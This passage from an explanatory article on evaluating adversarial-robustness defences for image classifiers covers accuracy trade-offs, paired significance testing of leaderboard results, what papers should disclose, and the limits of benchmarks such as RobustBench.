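of them correctly. For the top CIFAR-10 defence this is $93.68 - 19.97q$ percent. An undefended model with 99.5% ordinary accuracy, the best in Bunzel's comparison, would probably get almost nothing right under attack, so its figure is $99.5 - 99.5q$. The defence is more accurate overall once attackers manipulate more than about 7% of the pictures.

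The same calculation can reverse the ranking of two defences. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.19% ordinary and 69.71% robust accuracy. It is sixth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but it would beat the leader unless attackers manipulated more than about 27% of the pictures. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which won't be true if an attacker is trying to cause the most harmful ones.

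When the threat is random noise rather than an attacker, a more relevant measure is the probability that a model stays correct under a random change. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on this measure, using 229 models. In most cases, adversarial training did better than methods designed specifically for random changes, though it reduced accuracy on unaltered images more. A paper on defences against random noise should therefore include adversarial training among its baselines.

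### Is half a point a real lead?

When two defences are tested on the same images, the comparison depends on how many images only one of them protects. Suppose that defence A resists the attack on 7,050 of 10,000 images and defence B on 7,000, and that only one of them resists it on 600 images. Let $b$ be the number of images that only A protects and $c$ the number that only B protects. Then $b + c = 600$ and $b - c = 50$, so $b = 325$ and $c = 275$.

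If the defences were equally good, each of the 600 disagreements would be like a coin flip. The difference $b - c$ would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$, which gives

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{50}{\sqrt{600}} \approx 2.04.$$

The half-point lead is thus about two standard errors. The exact version of this calculation, McNemar's test, gives a 4.5% chance that two equally good defences would differ by at least this much in either direction.

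If the pairing were ignored and the results treated as two separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.65 points, and the same lead would be only 0.77 standard errors.

A quick way to check a leaderboard is to use the fact that a lead of $d$ images reaches two standard errors only if the two defences disagree on at most $d^2/4$ images. RobustBench's ImageNet scores come from a fixed tenth of the validation set, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. On those 5,000 images, the 0.12-point lead at the top of the ImageNet table is six images. That lead would be convincing only if the two networks disagreed on nine images or fewer, which is very unlikely for separately trained models, so they are effectively tied.

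The same test works for comparing attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses it to compare attacks that may change at most 50 pixels. The comparison uses 500 ImageNet images kept apart from the final evaluation and pools results over two models. An early version of the paper's new attack broke 32 images that an existing attack, Sparse-RS, did not, but missed 24 that Sparse-RS broke, a difference that could be due to chance. For the final version, the counts were 38 and 5, a clearly significant difference.

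Paired testing accounts for chance in the choice of images but not in training, and FastAT's leading methods varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs on the same images. It also assumes that the designer compared only one version of the defence. In the example, a version that is only as good as the defence it is compared with has about a 2.3% chance of coming out ahead by at least 50 images. With twenty such versions, the chance that at least one does so would be about 37% if their results were independent. The results would probably be correlated, which lowers the figure, but readers can't judge the test without knowing how many versions were compared.

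### What a paper should disclose

The best-known guidance is the checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applies it to a defence called Sabre, which could be broken by fixing one line of code, and finds several departures. Sabre's designers tried no adaptive or gradient-free attacks. Accuracy was higher under a 100-step attack than under a one-step attack, a sign that the longer attack wasn't working. The designers also reported about 30% robust accuracy for an older defence that has more than 90%, so their comparison with earlier work was wrong too.

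These checks mostly concern the attack. Combining them with the rules of RobustBench and FastAT, and with the evidence on leakage and reuse, gives a fuller list of what a paper should state:

- Which images the designers used for each choice, including the checkpoint. Using separate validation images costs little, as Rice and colleagues found.
- How many configurations they tried, including the ones that failed, and how they chose the final one.
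- All the data behind the model. This includes generated images, the pictures that the generator learned from, and any pretrained network.
- How they searched for duplicates of the test images, how many they found, and the score without them.
- The attacks, with the software version, number of steps, restarts and computing budget. To enforce its equal budgets, the AttackBench comparison by Cinà and colleagues counts every pass through the network in both directions. It also keeps the best result an attack found along the way, whereas many software libraries return only the last one.
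- The ordinary accuracy of the same network without the defence.
- The results of removing parts of the defence and of attacking with plain random noise, both of which are on the 2019 checklist.
- Working code, the trained weights, and a list of which test images survived the attack.

The list of surviving images is easy to publish and would let anyone run a paired test against a later defence. Public datasets have this advantage because two papers written years apart can use the same images. Working code matters just as much, and most of the public code that Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected for *AutoAdvExBench* would not run.

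### What shared rules cannot fix

Nobody can verify how many configurations a team tried, and the researchers themselves may not remember every early experiment. Researchers who adopt the best ideas from a leaderboard also benefit from other people's selection on the same images. Disclosure can't undo this, although the measured effect on CIFAR-10 has been small.

A score can also become outdated. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on testing defences, lists unchecked assumptions in this research. The most consequential, according to the review, is that a fixed set of attacks is enough to represent safety, because new attacks regularly expose weaknesses missed by sets that once seemed sufficient. The MeanSparse figures look like an example. Another assumption is that the model files on a leaderboard match the published code. Rerunning the attack on a file gives a correct score for that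 file, but it doesn't show that the training method in the paper would reproduce the model.

Shared rules also encourage researchers to work on the same narrow problem. To rank high on RobustBench, a defence has to do well at a limit of exactly 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and Scionis and colleagues found that rankings change considerably at other limits. *Auto-ART* adds that improvements in average robustness can hide failures, citing work in which robustness to the worst type of attack fell below the level of random guessing while the average rose. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, because small pixel changes and the standard corruptions may not represent the threats a deployed model faces.
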